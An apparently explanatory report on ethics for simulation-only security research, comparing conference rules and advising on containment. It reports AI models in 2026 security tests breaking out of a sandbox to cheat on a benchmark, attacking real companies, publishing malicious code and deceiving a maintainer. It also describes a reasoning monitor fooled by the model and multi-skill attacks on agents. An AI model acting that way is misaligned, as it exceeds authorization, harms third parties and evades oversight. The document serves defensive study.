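| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | On discovery, unless there are strong reasons to wait | By the rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions | No specific rule | An example of reducing harm; details in the USENIX policy | Report it, or discuss a plan, if the impact could be high | No specific rule |
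| Grounds for rejection | Missing or inadequate statement; unjustified delay in disclosure | Significant ethical or legal concerns; failure to disclose | Inadequate discussion of harms | No appendix despite ethical concerns | Too little evidence that authors addressed concerns | Too little evidence that authors addressed concerns |

The conferences differ more in what they ask authors to write than in what reviewers may object to. The ethics section is optional at NDSS, but authors must still anticipate the harms of both doing and publishing the work, and the committee can reject a paper "regardless of scientific merit" if they don't. Authors who omit the section could therefore have their paper rejected if a reviewer sees a risk they missed.

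Conferences differ on when researchers should tell the manufacturer about a flaw. IEEE S&P gave teams that submitted papers in November 2025 until the February 2026 deadline for rebuttals, the authors' answers to their reviewers. USENIX expected researchers to tell the manufacturer as soon as they found the flaw. If they had not done so before submitting, they had to argue that the delay was better for users.

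None of the six conferences exempts a study because its targets were simulated. CCS requires an appendix only for papers that raise ethical concerns, but its examples of such papers include "real-world vulnerability analysis". The pacemaker team needs the appendix because it analyzed the software of a real product, even though it ran its attack only on a laptop. A team that attacks a network protocol it invented has a better case for leaving the appendix out, though CCS advises authors who are in doubt to include one.

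### The USENIX Security guidelines step by step

The 2026 guidelines from USENIX are the most detailed of the six sets of rules, and they are useful to authors submitting elsewhere. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) is a longer introduction to the method for researchers who have not used it before. The analysis has four parts:

1. Stakeholders. Authors consider everyone the research may affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself. They explain how the research procedures affected each stakeholder and how publication may do so, now and in the future. The pacemaker team would list patients, doctors, hospitals and the manufacturer. The experiment affects almost none of them, but publication could affect them all.
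2. Impacts. Authors name the ethical principles they used, and USENIX suggests starting with the four in the Menlo Report. They then look for tangible harms, such as financial loss, and for violations of rights. Studying data that users expected to stay private can violate their rights even if nobody loses money or gets hurt.
3. Mitigations. Authors describe what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain. The pacemaker team might report that the manufacturer has released an update, but that patients who rarely visit a clinic will go without it for months.
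4. Decisions. Authors explain why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it. They can weigh harms against benefits, or concentrate on avoiding violations of people's rights. If the two approaches lead to different conclusions, they explain why they followed one of them. USENIX also encourages them to state and justify any assumptions about how likely an outcome is.

The fourth part matters most for a simulation-only study, because running the study on isolated machines can justify only the decision to do the research. USENIX also expects authors and reviewers to accept that sometimes the most ethical choice is to abandon the research or not publish it.

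One shortcut USENIX warns authors against is making a decision first and then looking for an ethical argument to support it. They should instead ask how someone outside the project would judge the work.

It is also not enough for authors to follow an earlier paper's procedure, because circumstances differ and repeating a study may bring smaller benefits once its results are known. The first team to show that a pacemaker accepts forged commands might persuade manufacturers to change their designs, but a tenth may teach defenders very little while giving criminals another working example.

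IRB approval is not sufficient. USENIX does not expect review boards to understand security research or know the field's norms, so discussion of IRB approval will usually be only part of the statement. Likewise, CCS considers institutional approval neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient, NDSS warns that an exemption from IRB review may not be enough, and ASIACCS wants evidence beyond approval.

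The guidelines also give advice on particular situations, such as deceiving participants, breaking a website's terms of service and exposing team members to disturbing material. Authors who think of their work as simulated may not realize that the advice on live services can apply to it. A team that attacks a commercial AI model through its public interface is testing a live service, even if every company and customer in its test prompts is imaginary. The team has to consider the costs to the provider and the effects on other users, and look for ways to scale down the experiment.

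If researchers discover afterwards that their work caused harm, USENIX wants them to document the harm and explain what they have done to repair it. But under its guidelines, researchers act unethically if they foresee the harm, go ahead anyway and then write up the lessons.

### The backlash and the 2027 rules

In 2025, USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in every paper, and the rule surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of papers in the first submission cycle, primarily because they lacked ethics sections. This figure presumably excludes most papers rejected on scientific merit, since conferences of this rank normally reject far more than a fifth of submissions.

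More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One remembered thinking more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference. But a program chair said of the new requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the rejections.

Several interviewees worried that strict enforcement would produce mere compliance. One compared it to complicated password rules, which make passwords less secure by leading people to reuse them. Two junior researchers gave some evidence that this was already happening, describing copying text from other papers or having a language model write the ethics section. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but people who care about ethics were probably more likely to take part, so the habit may be more widespread than the interviews suggest.

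Half of the interviewees also complained that conferences change their guidelines from year to year, and one had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds.

Hantke and colleagues still recommended making the section mandatory, with clearly defined exceptions. For 2027, USENIX instead made its ethics appendix voluntary, though "strongly encouraged". It expects most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, and may ask authors for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds.

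A voluntary ethics section works only if authors recognize that their research raises a problem to write about. One interviewee said that the papers with the most serious ethical problems come from authors who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". Authors who assume that a simulator removes every risk fit that description.

The 2027 IEEE S&P rules deal with this better. Authors must fill in an ethics field on the submission form and, if the paper is accepted, add the section to the paper. They can still write "None", but the organizers expect this to be rare and encourage authors to explain how they reached that conclusion.

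IEEE S&P has also added a rule on dual-use research. Authors who develop new tools, including "new modes of attack", should discuss in detail whether and how someone could use them for harm. The rule depends on what the authors built, so it applies equally to an attack that has only run in a simulator. Separate instructions cover experiments on other people's live systems.

The other two calls for 2027 changed less. NDSS kept its ethics text from 2026. ACM ASIACCS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 introduces an appendix of at most half a page for papers that raise ethical concerns, and requires nothing from authors who believe their papers raise none.

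### Where the Code still appears

In 2024, the ACM CCS call for papers linked to the ACM Code, while those of USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS linked to the Menlo Report. For 2026, ACM CCS follows the USENIX policy, which recommends the Menlo Report and a 2023 paper on ethical frameworks in computer security but does not mention the Code.

The 2026 CCS call still names the Code, but in a passage on the integrity of peer review, which is mainly about misconduct such as reviewers colluding to accept one another's papers. Conferences sponsored by SIGSAC, ACM's special interest group on security, must follow the Code and ACM's policy against harassment, while authors and reviewers must follow ACM's publications policies. The Code therefore still has a formal place at CCS, but reviewers will look to the USENIX guidelines for what an ethics appendix should contain. ASIACCS is also an ACM conference,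 but its 2026 and 2027 calls don't mention the Code.

ACM's publications policies have more force than the Code for CCS authors, who accept them by submitting. One covers research involving human participants, and ACM can retract a paper that violates it. The pacemaker team has no participants, so this policy would hardly affect the team. That would change if the team invited cardiologists to use the simulator and recorded how they responded to the attack.

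The Code has had more influence on artificial intelligence conferences. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adapted its code of conduct from the ACM's, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted the ACM Code in 2020. The machine learning conference ICLR has its own code, but it shares several principles with the ACM's, such as avoiding harm and contributing to human well-being.

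NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, also has its own code of ethics, and authors must answer a checklist question asking whether their research conforms to it. Some of the security researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted a similar checklist because it would give authors a structure and reduce rejections over formalities. A checklist makes it harder to overlook a topic, but authors can still tick a box without thinking, just as they can copy a paragraph.

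### What an author who cites only the Code still owes

Suppose the pacemaker team's whole ethics statement reads "This work complies with the ACM Code of Ethics." Under the calls described above, the team would still owe each conference something more:

- USENIX Security: under the 2026 rules, a stakeholder analysis with separate reasons for doing and for publishing the research. The 2027 rules don't make this compulsory, but reviewers can ask for much the same information.
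- IEEE S&P: under the 2027 rules, a detailed account of how someone could use the attack for harm. The team must also tell the manufacturer about the flaw by the rebuttal deadline, unless the chairs allow more time.
- Euro S&P: a discussion, in the body of the paper, of the harms that could come from the experiment and from publication.
- CCS: an appendix that weighs risks against benefits and describes the steps taken to limit harm, including disclosure to the manufacturer.
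- NDSS: evidence that the team has dealt with the possible consequences of publication, and a report or plan of disclosure, since a flaw in a pacemaker could have a high impact.
- ASIACCS: under the 2027 rules, half a page at most on the ethical and legal issues, with evidence that the team has considered them carefully.
- NeurIPS: an answer about the conference's own code. The ACL is the most receptive to a citation of the ACM Code, but its reviewers would still need to know how the team applied the principles to this attack.

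## Setting up and checking a simulated experiment

When authors write that an attack ran "only in simulation", they are making a factual claim, and reviewers can ask for evidence of containment and fidelity. Containment measures keep the experiment from reaching anything outside its test environment, so they determine who could get hurt while it runs. Fidelity is how closely the simulated target behaves like the real one, and it limits what the authors can claim about real systems.

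### What papers call simulation

Security papers use the word "simulation" for several different set-ups. The simplest is a mathematical model, in which the target is a set of equations. Driving, drone and power-grid simulators are larger programs that imitate a vehicle or a network over time. Some researchers run real software in containers or virtual machines, which isolate it from the rest of the computer. Others attach real industrial controllers to a simulated process, such as a water tank that exists only in software. A few attack a test machine over the public internet.

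| Set-up | What the experiment could still harm | Evidence a reader should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | People whose confidential data went into the model | The source of the data; no proof of isolation |
| Driving, drone or power-grid simulator | Volunteers who operate it; real equipment, if the same software can control it | A statement that no real equipment was connected |
| Containers or virtual machines running real software | The host computer, the laboratory's network and anything it can reach | Rules that block outgoing traffic, a test of those rules, and logs kept outside the environment |
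| Real controllers with a simulated process | The controllers, people near any connected machinery, and other devices on the network | A separate network, outputs wired only to the simulator, and a manual cut-off |
| Test target on the public internet | Unrelated systems and the networks in between | The owner's permission, a firewall that allows only the target's address, and traffic logs |

For the first two set-ups, a sentence in the paper is usually enough. Drone simulators need a little more care because many run the same flight software as real drones, so a wrong setting could send a command to a real one.

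A virtual machine runs its own operating system, while containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in that kernel can let a program escape the container, so a team that runs malicious code in a container should explain why it provided enough isolation.

When an experiment uses real controllers, the main danger is that an attack reaches other equipment. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that even an ordinary network scan could have catastrophic effects in a power plant, because industrial systems are delicate. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept their attacking program in an isolated sandbox, recorded its traffic from outside and verified that they had reset the equipment between runs.

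A study whose test target is on the public internet isn't simulation-only, because the target isn't isolated. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito examined 54 papers about AI agents that carry out attacks autonomously, and found four whose experiments reached a dedicated test system over the public internet. They thought these papers might have needed an ethics review, since an accident could affect unrelated third parties.

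Of the 54 papers, 91% described at least one measure to protect the experiment or its immediate target, but only 33% described more than one. Happe and Cito counted target limits written into an AI model's prompt as a measure, so the 91% figure is weaker evidence of protection than it appears. However, some laboratories may have taken precautions they didn't report.

### The containment failures of 2026

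In the summer of 2026, several organizations discovered that AI models had attacked real systems during security tests. AI developers run such tests before releasing a model to find out how well it can hack. They usually set it a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. They also switch off some of the model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so they depend more on containment.

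OpenAI made the first disclosure on July 21. Its models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

The news prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. They involved seven runs of exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the open internet. The earliest incident was in January, about six months before anyone noticed the problem.

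The exercises had real consequences, according to Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company behind it in four runs. It gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

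According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real business or website, but its initial review missed that this one did. The models' instructions gave the correct internal addresses for the target, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

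Searching the records afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but it had overlooked another set of runs with internet access. It discovered the January incident only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

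Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had described what they found as part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued the task. It regretted making such strong claims in July about what Claude believed.

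Other developers had used Irregular's exercises too. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta confirmed the next day that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta said the model had not escaped from a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack.

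Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said that Gemini treated the three websites as within the scope of the test and stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

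The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of an exercise on simulated networks. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

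Anthropic and AISI stopped the affected tests and tightened their controls, and Irregular disabled the exercise that used the real company's name. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently. In a letter, US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

Before the review in July, Anthropic could have written "all experiments were run in simulation" in good faith. The sentence would have accurately described the intended design and nearly every run, but not the runs that hurt someone. AISI could have written that all its targets were simulated, which was true of the targets it assigned, but its agents could also reach the rest of the internet. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was isolated.

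An author should therefore replace the sentence with a statement a reviewer can check, such as "Before each run, we confirmed that the test machine could not reach any outside address. The firewall, which the attack code could not alter, recorded no outgoing connections." This separates what the team tested from what it assumed, though it doesn't prove that nothing escaped.

### Checking containment before a run

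The amount of checking should depend on what the attack can do. Happe and colleagues point out that researchers can list a traditional hacking tool's possible actions in advance, while an AI agent's are much harder to predict. A fixed script normally contacts only the targets its author chose. The pacemaker team could probably finish its checks in a few minutes by turning off the laptop's wireless connections, which matters because some real implants accept radio commands. Malware that spreads by itself needs much stricter containment, even if it is a simple program.

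The team should first list every route out of the test environment, including wireless connections, shared folders, remote-administration links and automatic updates. It should block them all, reopen only the ones it needs, and then try to reach an outside address from inside. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. By default, they should allow no connection except the one to the AI model.

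Fictional names also need rechecking, because someone can register a matching domain after the team has built the exercise. Irregular now recommends doing this before each run. A simpler precaution is to use names ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

The environment should not contain passwords or access keys that work anywhere else. The team should also delete accounts and files between runs. In AISI's exercise, one agent left accounts online that later agents found and used, so supposedly independent runs affected one another.

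Many experiments depend on other people's services, such as a rented server or a public software library. The team should find out whether each provider permits the test and what the attack might send to its service. If an agent needs to download tools, the team can often copy them into the environment beforehand. The agent then can't find a tool that nobody anticipated, which weakens a test of its capabilities but is probably acceptable in most attack papers.

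A second limit is useful only if it still works when the first fails. If malicious code takes over a test machine, it may be able to switch off that machine's firewall, but not a separate firewall on the laboratory's router. Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

Instructions in a prompt are a weak limit because they work only if the model follows them. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A firewall would avoid this problem because it blocks connections regardless of the model's reasoning.

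Good instructions still help, and Anthropic now recommends that they list the permitted targets and actions. It also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false. Testers should also confirm that the exercise can be solved by permitted means. Errors in some of AISI's prompts led agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going outside the intended scope, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without such errors. Before the real test, Anthropic wants testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

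The team also needs a stop procedure that specifies who is watching the run, what would make them end it and how they would do so. AISI terminated every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its first alert on July 28. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, and AISI noticed it through general security monitoring because the exercise itself had no monitoring. Anthropic and AISI have both since turned to monitoring that can block an action during a run. If real machinery is involved, the team should have a physical switch that works even if the software fails.

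### Whom to tell if containment fails

The researchers should stop the experiment, keep the logs and tell their own security staff. They should then contact the owners of any affected systems as soon as possible, since the owners may not know anything has happened. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and notified the organizations on July 27. Neither of the two it could reach had detected the activity.

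The operators of any services the attack used may be able to help. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Other teams using the same set-up also need a warning, because they may have the same fault. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If the attack exposed personal data, a university team should also tell its IRB and data protection office, even if the IRB had decided the study was outside its remit.

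Organizations disagree about whether to tell the public about incidents. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt it did not need to disclose the incidents publicly. AISI published its findings within about a week so that others could learn from them.

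If isolation fails during an experiment, researchers who rely on it in a paper to defend the experiment's ethics have to report the failure, or their defense is false. They can leave out the victims' names and any details that would help someone repeat the attack.

### Fidelity and the power-grid studies

Stronger containment can make an experiment less realistic. Irregular argues that some exercises lose fidelity without internet access, because real attackers use the internet. An author can reasonably accept this loss for safety, but then has to make more modest claims.

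Two studies of the same kind of attack on power grids show how much the results can depend on the model. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) asked what would happen if an attacker took control of many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and heaters, and switched them on together. A grid has to keep supply and demand balanced at every moment, and a sudden rise in demand can overload power lines. When an overloaded line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may then fail as well.

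Soltan and colleagues simulated the attack on models of real grids. In a small model of a grid in the western United States, a 30% rise in demand shut down all the generators. In a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a rise of only 1% caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of the demand. They estimated that the 1% rise would take about 210,000 air conditioners, or one each in 1.5% of Polish households.

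Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) returned to the question in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They built a tool that models in detail how a grid's protective equipment responds as a failure spreads. These protections include load shedding, which deliberately disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid. They applied the tool to a large regional grid in North America with more than 5,000 buses, the points where power lines, generators and customers connect. They also tried stronger versions of the attack. Some attacks split the grid or led to controlled load shedding, but the protections prevented a total blackout under a wide variety of attacks.

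The protections probably explain much of the difference, but the two teams also studied different grids. A fairer comparison would run the Polish model with and without the detailed protections. Huang and colleagues' result also comes from a simulation, and evidence that one of the protections fails in practice could overturn it.

*BlackIoT* states in its full title that such an attack "can disrupt the power grid", and Huang and colleagues also found disruption, so their study doesn't make the first one dishonest. But the Polish result doesn't justify claiming that hijacking 210,000 air conditioners would black out Poland. To be honest about a system's limitations, as principle 1.3 of the Code requires, an author could write: "In our model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a 1% rise in demand cut off 86% of the load. More detailed modeling of the grid's protections could reduce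 this figure considerably."

Where possible, authors should say whether the simulation is likely to overstate or understate the attack's damage. Leaving out protections usually makes an attack look more damaging, while leaving out a real weakness makes it look less damaging. Authors can also compare the model with records of real events, such as the sudden loss of a power station, without attacking anything. A more accurate model supports stronger claims, but it also makes the attack more likely to work on a real system.

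An AI agent being tested may also recognize that its surroundings are simulated and act differently. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about using the 30% figure to predict what they would do on the real internet.

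## Whether running only in simulation settles the ethical question

If containment holds and the paper describes its simulator accurately, then the attack never touched a real system. This is a strong defense of the experiment but a much weaker justification for publishing the results, though some authors treat it as closing the ethical question.

### The case for an exemption

Encore and the hypocrite commits, the two studies that did most to bring about the conference rules, involved people who had not agreed to take part. A simulation-only study has no human subjects whose consent the researchers need. No one's device fails, and the researchers enter no system without permission.

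Simulation may also be the most responsible way to study a danger. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) studies how pedestrians' patterned T-shirts could make an autonomous car see a stop sign. The study used CARLA, a driving simulator, because a physical test would have been expensive and might have endangered pedestrians. In PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues attacked real industrial controllers but simulated the machinery to avoid damaging equipment. If reviewers gave no credit for such choices, researchers would have less reason to make them.

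An advocate can also argue that publication is unlikely to lead to harm. For a criminal to hurt anyone with a published attack, the criminal has to decide to use it, the attack has to work outside the simulator, defenders have to leave the weakness unfixed, and the paper has to provide something the criminal couldn't easily get elsewhere. If each of these is unlikely, all of them together are very unlikely, whereas defenders can start to benefit as soon as they read the paper.

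Some studies support parts of this argument. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether images placed in a street could make a simulated car stop or leave its lane, using three open-source driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Some images caused a program's machine learning model to make wrong predictions, but these didn't always change how the car drove, because other parts of the program, such as rules based on GPS, overrode them. An attack that works on one component may therefore fail against a whole vehicle.

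The claim that a technique is already public can also be true. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) tested existing general-purpose coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) on deliberately vulnerable programs in isolated containers. The study introduced no new attack method and found no new vulnerabilities. Anyone with access to the same agents could have run a similar test, so the paper probably gave criminals little they didn't already have.

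Defenders may have no other way to learn about a weakness. In *FlyBlind*, Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) flew a simulated drone over a 5G test network that it shared with other subscribers. Their attacker was an ordinary subscriber who sent a lot of permitted upload traffic, which delayed the drone's position reports. The operator's information fell about 12 seconds behind, and the displayed position was wrong by tens of meters. The usual measures of connection quality still looked healthy, so an operator who watched only those would not have known about the problem. Reserving a minimum share of upload capacity for the drone fixed it.

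### How papers make the case

Two recent papers on AI agents answered the NeurIPS checklist question about ethics by pointing to their test environments.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a hacking agent that revises itself. When an attempt fails, the system condenses the log, diagnoses the failure and produces several altered versions of the agent's instructions and tools. It then tries again with the most promising versions, up to 16 times per target. Across three sets of hacking exercises and four AI models, its success rate was on average 13.6 percentage points higher than that of the original agent given 16 attempts.

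In their answer, Fan and colleagues wrote that they worked "on controlled benchmark environments rather than live targets". They also cited network restrictions and their discussion of dual-use risk, in which they concede that agents like theirs may make unauthorized attacks cheaper. They left the remedy to "follow-up work", which they said should keep to controlled benchmarks, responsible release and explicit limits on authorization. The checklist also asks about safeguards for releasing risky material, and in the May 2026 version the answer to that question was still the placeholder "TODO".

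*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. It spreads an attack over several skills so that each one looks harmless. In its medical example, one skill plays down a patient's recently discontinued drugs, another lowers the severity of any warning about them, and a third omits low-priority warnings from the summary, so the doctor never sees that two drugs interact dangerously.

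Zhu and colleagues built 213 such cases from skills in a public marketplace and ran them on three agent products with eight AI models. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average. When the team undid one of the changes in a three-skill attack, the success rate fell to between 13% and 18%, so most of the harm came from the combination.

The paper's answer to the NeurIPS question begins "All experiments run in controlled sandboxes", but it also reports that the researchers warned the affected marketplace operators and gave them time to respond. Elsewhere, the researchers acknowledge the dual-use risk of releasing the attacks and promise to restrict access to them, though a footnote links to a public repository for the code and data. They describe their success rates as a stress test, not a forecast of results in real use.

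Driving researchers give similar answers. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) cites its use of simulation and its defensive purpose but notes a possible dual-use risk. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) cites public benchmarks, simulated tests and the absence of human subjects, private data and real deployment. It also cites a constraint that makes the simulated adversary behave realistically. The constraint helps prevent false confidence in a driving system, but it is a strange safeguard against misuse, because realistic attacks are the most likely to work on a road.

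*SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of cars, robots and drones, handles the matter better because it covers experiments and dual-use in separate paragraphs, so a reviewer can judge each claim separately. The paragraph on experiments, headed "No harmful experiments", covers the use of public datasets and simulators. The one on dual-use explains that the authors left out step-by-step instructions and exploit code.

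The ACM Code plays little part in these arguments. The NeurIPS answers refer to that conference's own code, Zhou and colleagues rely on the Menlo Report, and Wong and colleagues name no ethical framework in their short ethics section. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a study of 80 papers on the security of language technology, does mention the Code. It assumes good intent on the grounds that major conferences and journals oblige authors to follow the Code. That assumption is courteous in a survey, but a reviewer judging a particular paper needs to know what its authors did.

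### What a sandbox leaves open

Running an attack only in a sandbox doesn't limit where a reader can run it. Happe and Cito call an autonomous attack agent "re-pointable", because anyone who obtains it can aim it at someone who never agreed to a test. Attackers already use tools of this kind. Happe and colleagues report that someone used an open-source framework to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously, though they don't say whether it came from academic research.

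The absence of human subjects doesn't settle the ethical question either, because the people a criminal later attacks using the research would not have been subjects of the experiment anyway.

Automating an attack can add to the risk even when the techniques are already public. Criminals may know every step and still lack the time or skill to carry it out, so a program that does it for them gives them a new capability. Happe and colleagues argue that even a minor improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper or lets attackers overwhelm defenders. *Baselines Before Architecture* shows some awareness of this risk, withholding its full logs to avoid distributing a collection of working attack code even though it introduced no new technique.

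A paper gives attackers little new help if it measures something an ordinary coding agent can already do on request. Fan and colleagues can't rely on this defense, because their main result is that CyberEvolver outperforms existing agents. An author who claims that a tool beats everything available shouldn't also claim in the ethics statement that it gives attackers nothing new.

The argument that harm is remote has a similar weakness, because the conditions for harm tend to occur together rather than independently. A team that chooses a widely used target and models it closely makes the attack both more likely to work elsewhere and more attractive to criminals. A paper also has many readers over many years, and misuse by just one of them is enough to cause harm.

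An AI attack tool may become more dangerous after publication without anyone changing it. Happe and colleagues write that the developers of Cochise, an AI hacking tool, reported that its success improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of AI models released around November 2025. A low success rate in a simulator is therefore only temporary reassurance if users can later switch to a better model.

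The benefit to defenders is the best reason to publish, but it is stronger for some papers than for others. Sonaglio and colleagues offer a specific fix that a network operator can make. Zhu and colleagues tested a scanner that examines skills together, which made attacks that pass from one skill to the next much easier to detect. The scanner, which they call a proof of concept, was less effective against attacks whose parts work independently. Operators of skill marketplaces still need to know about the problem, but the published defense does not yet match the published attack. This is a better reason to tell operators how the attack works than to give everyone 213 working examples.

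### Whether low fidelity makes an attack safer

The more closely a simulated car, drone or power station matches the real one, the more both manufacturers and criminals can learn from an attack on it. Advocates of the exemption often argue that a paper may be harmless because its results may not transfer from the simulator to the real world, but defenders need results that do transfer.

Low-fidelity simulation is usually safer, but it reduces the benefit of the research as well as the risk. If an author writes in the introduction that an attack threatens millions of cars and in the ethics statement that it probably wouldn't work on any of them, at least one of those claims must be corrected.

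However, the trade-off sometimes favors defenders, who may need to know only that a weakness exists, while an attacker has to get every detail right. An operator can reserve upload capacity for a drone without knowing whether the delay on a real network would be 12 seconds or 5. Wong and colleagues' finding that other parts of a driving program can overrule a deceived model also helps designers, who can add such checks, more than attackers, who learn mainly that their task is harder.

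In other cases, a crude simulation helps the attacker more than the manufacturer. It gives the attacker a lead to try repeatedly, and only one attempt has to succeed. The manufacturer may use the simulation's crudeness as an excuse not to pay for a repair until someone proves that the attack works on its product.

Authors who argue that an attack won't transfer should therefore provide evidence. Some simulated attacks do transfer. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb a drone's stabilized camera so that it tracked the wrong target. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in simulation and then worked on a commercial drone. This is only one case, and researchers may be more likely to publish physical tests that succeed, but it rules out a general assumption that simulated attacks won't work on real systems.

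It also matters which part of the experiment is simulated. An attack usually exploits a weakness in one component, and if that component is real, simulating the rest may offer little protection. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, for example, the controllers and the connections through which the agents attacked them were real. One set of exercises in CyberEvolver's tests contains 40 tasks based on real-world vulnerabilities. The machines were isolated, but an agent that learned to exploit one of those flaws could do so on any system where it remained unpatched.

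A reviewer of a simulation-only study can ask what a criminal would have to change before using the attack on a real target. The simulator provides almost no protection after publication if the criminal only has to change a network address, but it provides a great deal if they would have to obtain confidential plans, break into a control center and rebuild the attack for different equipment.

### What authors do in practice

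Happe and Cito's audit of 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on autonomous attack agents gives some evidence of how authors divide their attention between the experiment and later misuse. Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through Scopus, a database of academic literature, and the other 19 among works that cited two early papers, one of which was their own. They excluded benchmarks and studies that only measured what existing models can do.

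They then assessed each paper on eleven dimensions, drawn mainly from the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules of the six conferences compared earlier.

| Dimension | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Ethics discussion | 37% had a titled section; 31% discussed ethics elsewhere |
| Stakeholders and benefits | 56% named two or more stakeholders who benefit; 44% named one |
| Harms against benefits | 7% weighed them and explained the decision; 37% mentioned both |
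| Dual-use | 35% gave a concrete example or effect; 22% only mentioned it |
| Future AI models | 4% considered that better models could increase harm; 13% discussed only the advantages |
| Safeguards for the experiment | 33% described two or more; 57% described one |
| Ethics review | 2% reported a screening; 17% might have needed a review but reported none |
| New vulnerabilities | 2% found some and told the vendors; the rest found none |
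| Bypassed AI safeguards | 17% bypassed a model's safeguards and did not report telling its provider; 6% chose a model with weaker ones |
| Release | 39% released code; 11% published only attack prompts; 7% withheld or restricted code for security; 43% did not say |
| Advice for defenders | 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers; 24% gave general advice |

Of the papers, 91% described at least one safeguard for the experiment and 57% recognized dual-use risk, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure against misuse. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of countermeasure as concrete: reporting a vulnerability or bypassed safeguard to someone who could fix it, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. If general security advice also counts, the share rises to about a third.

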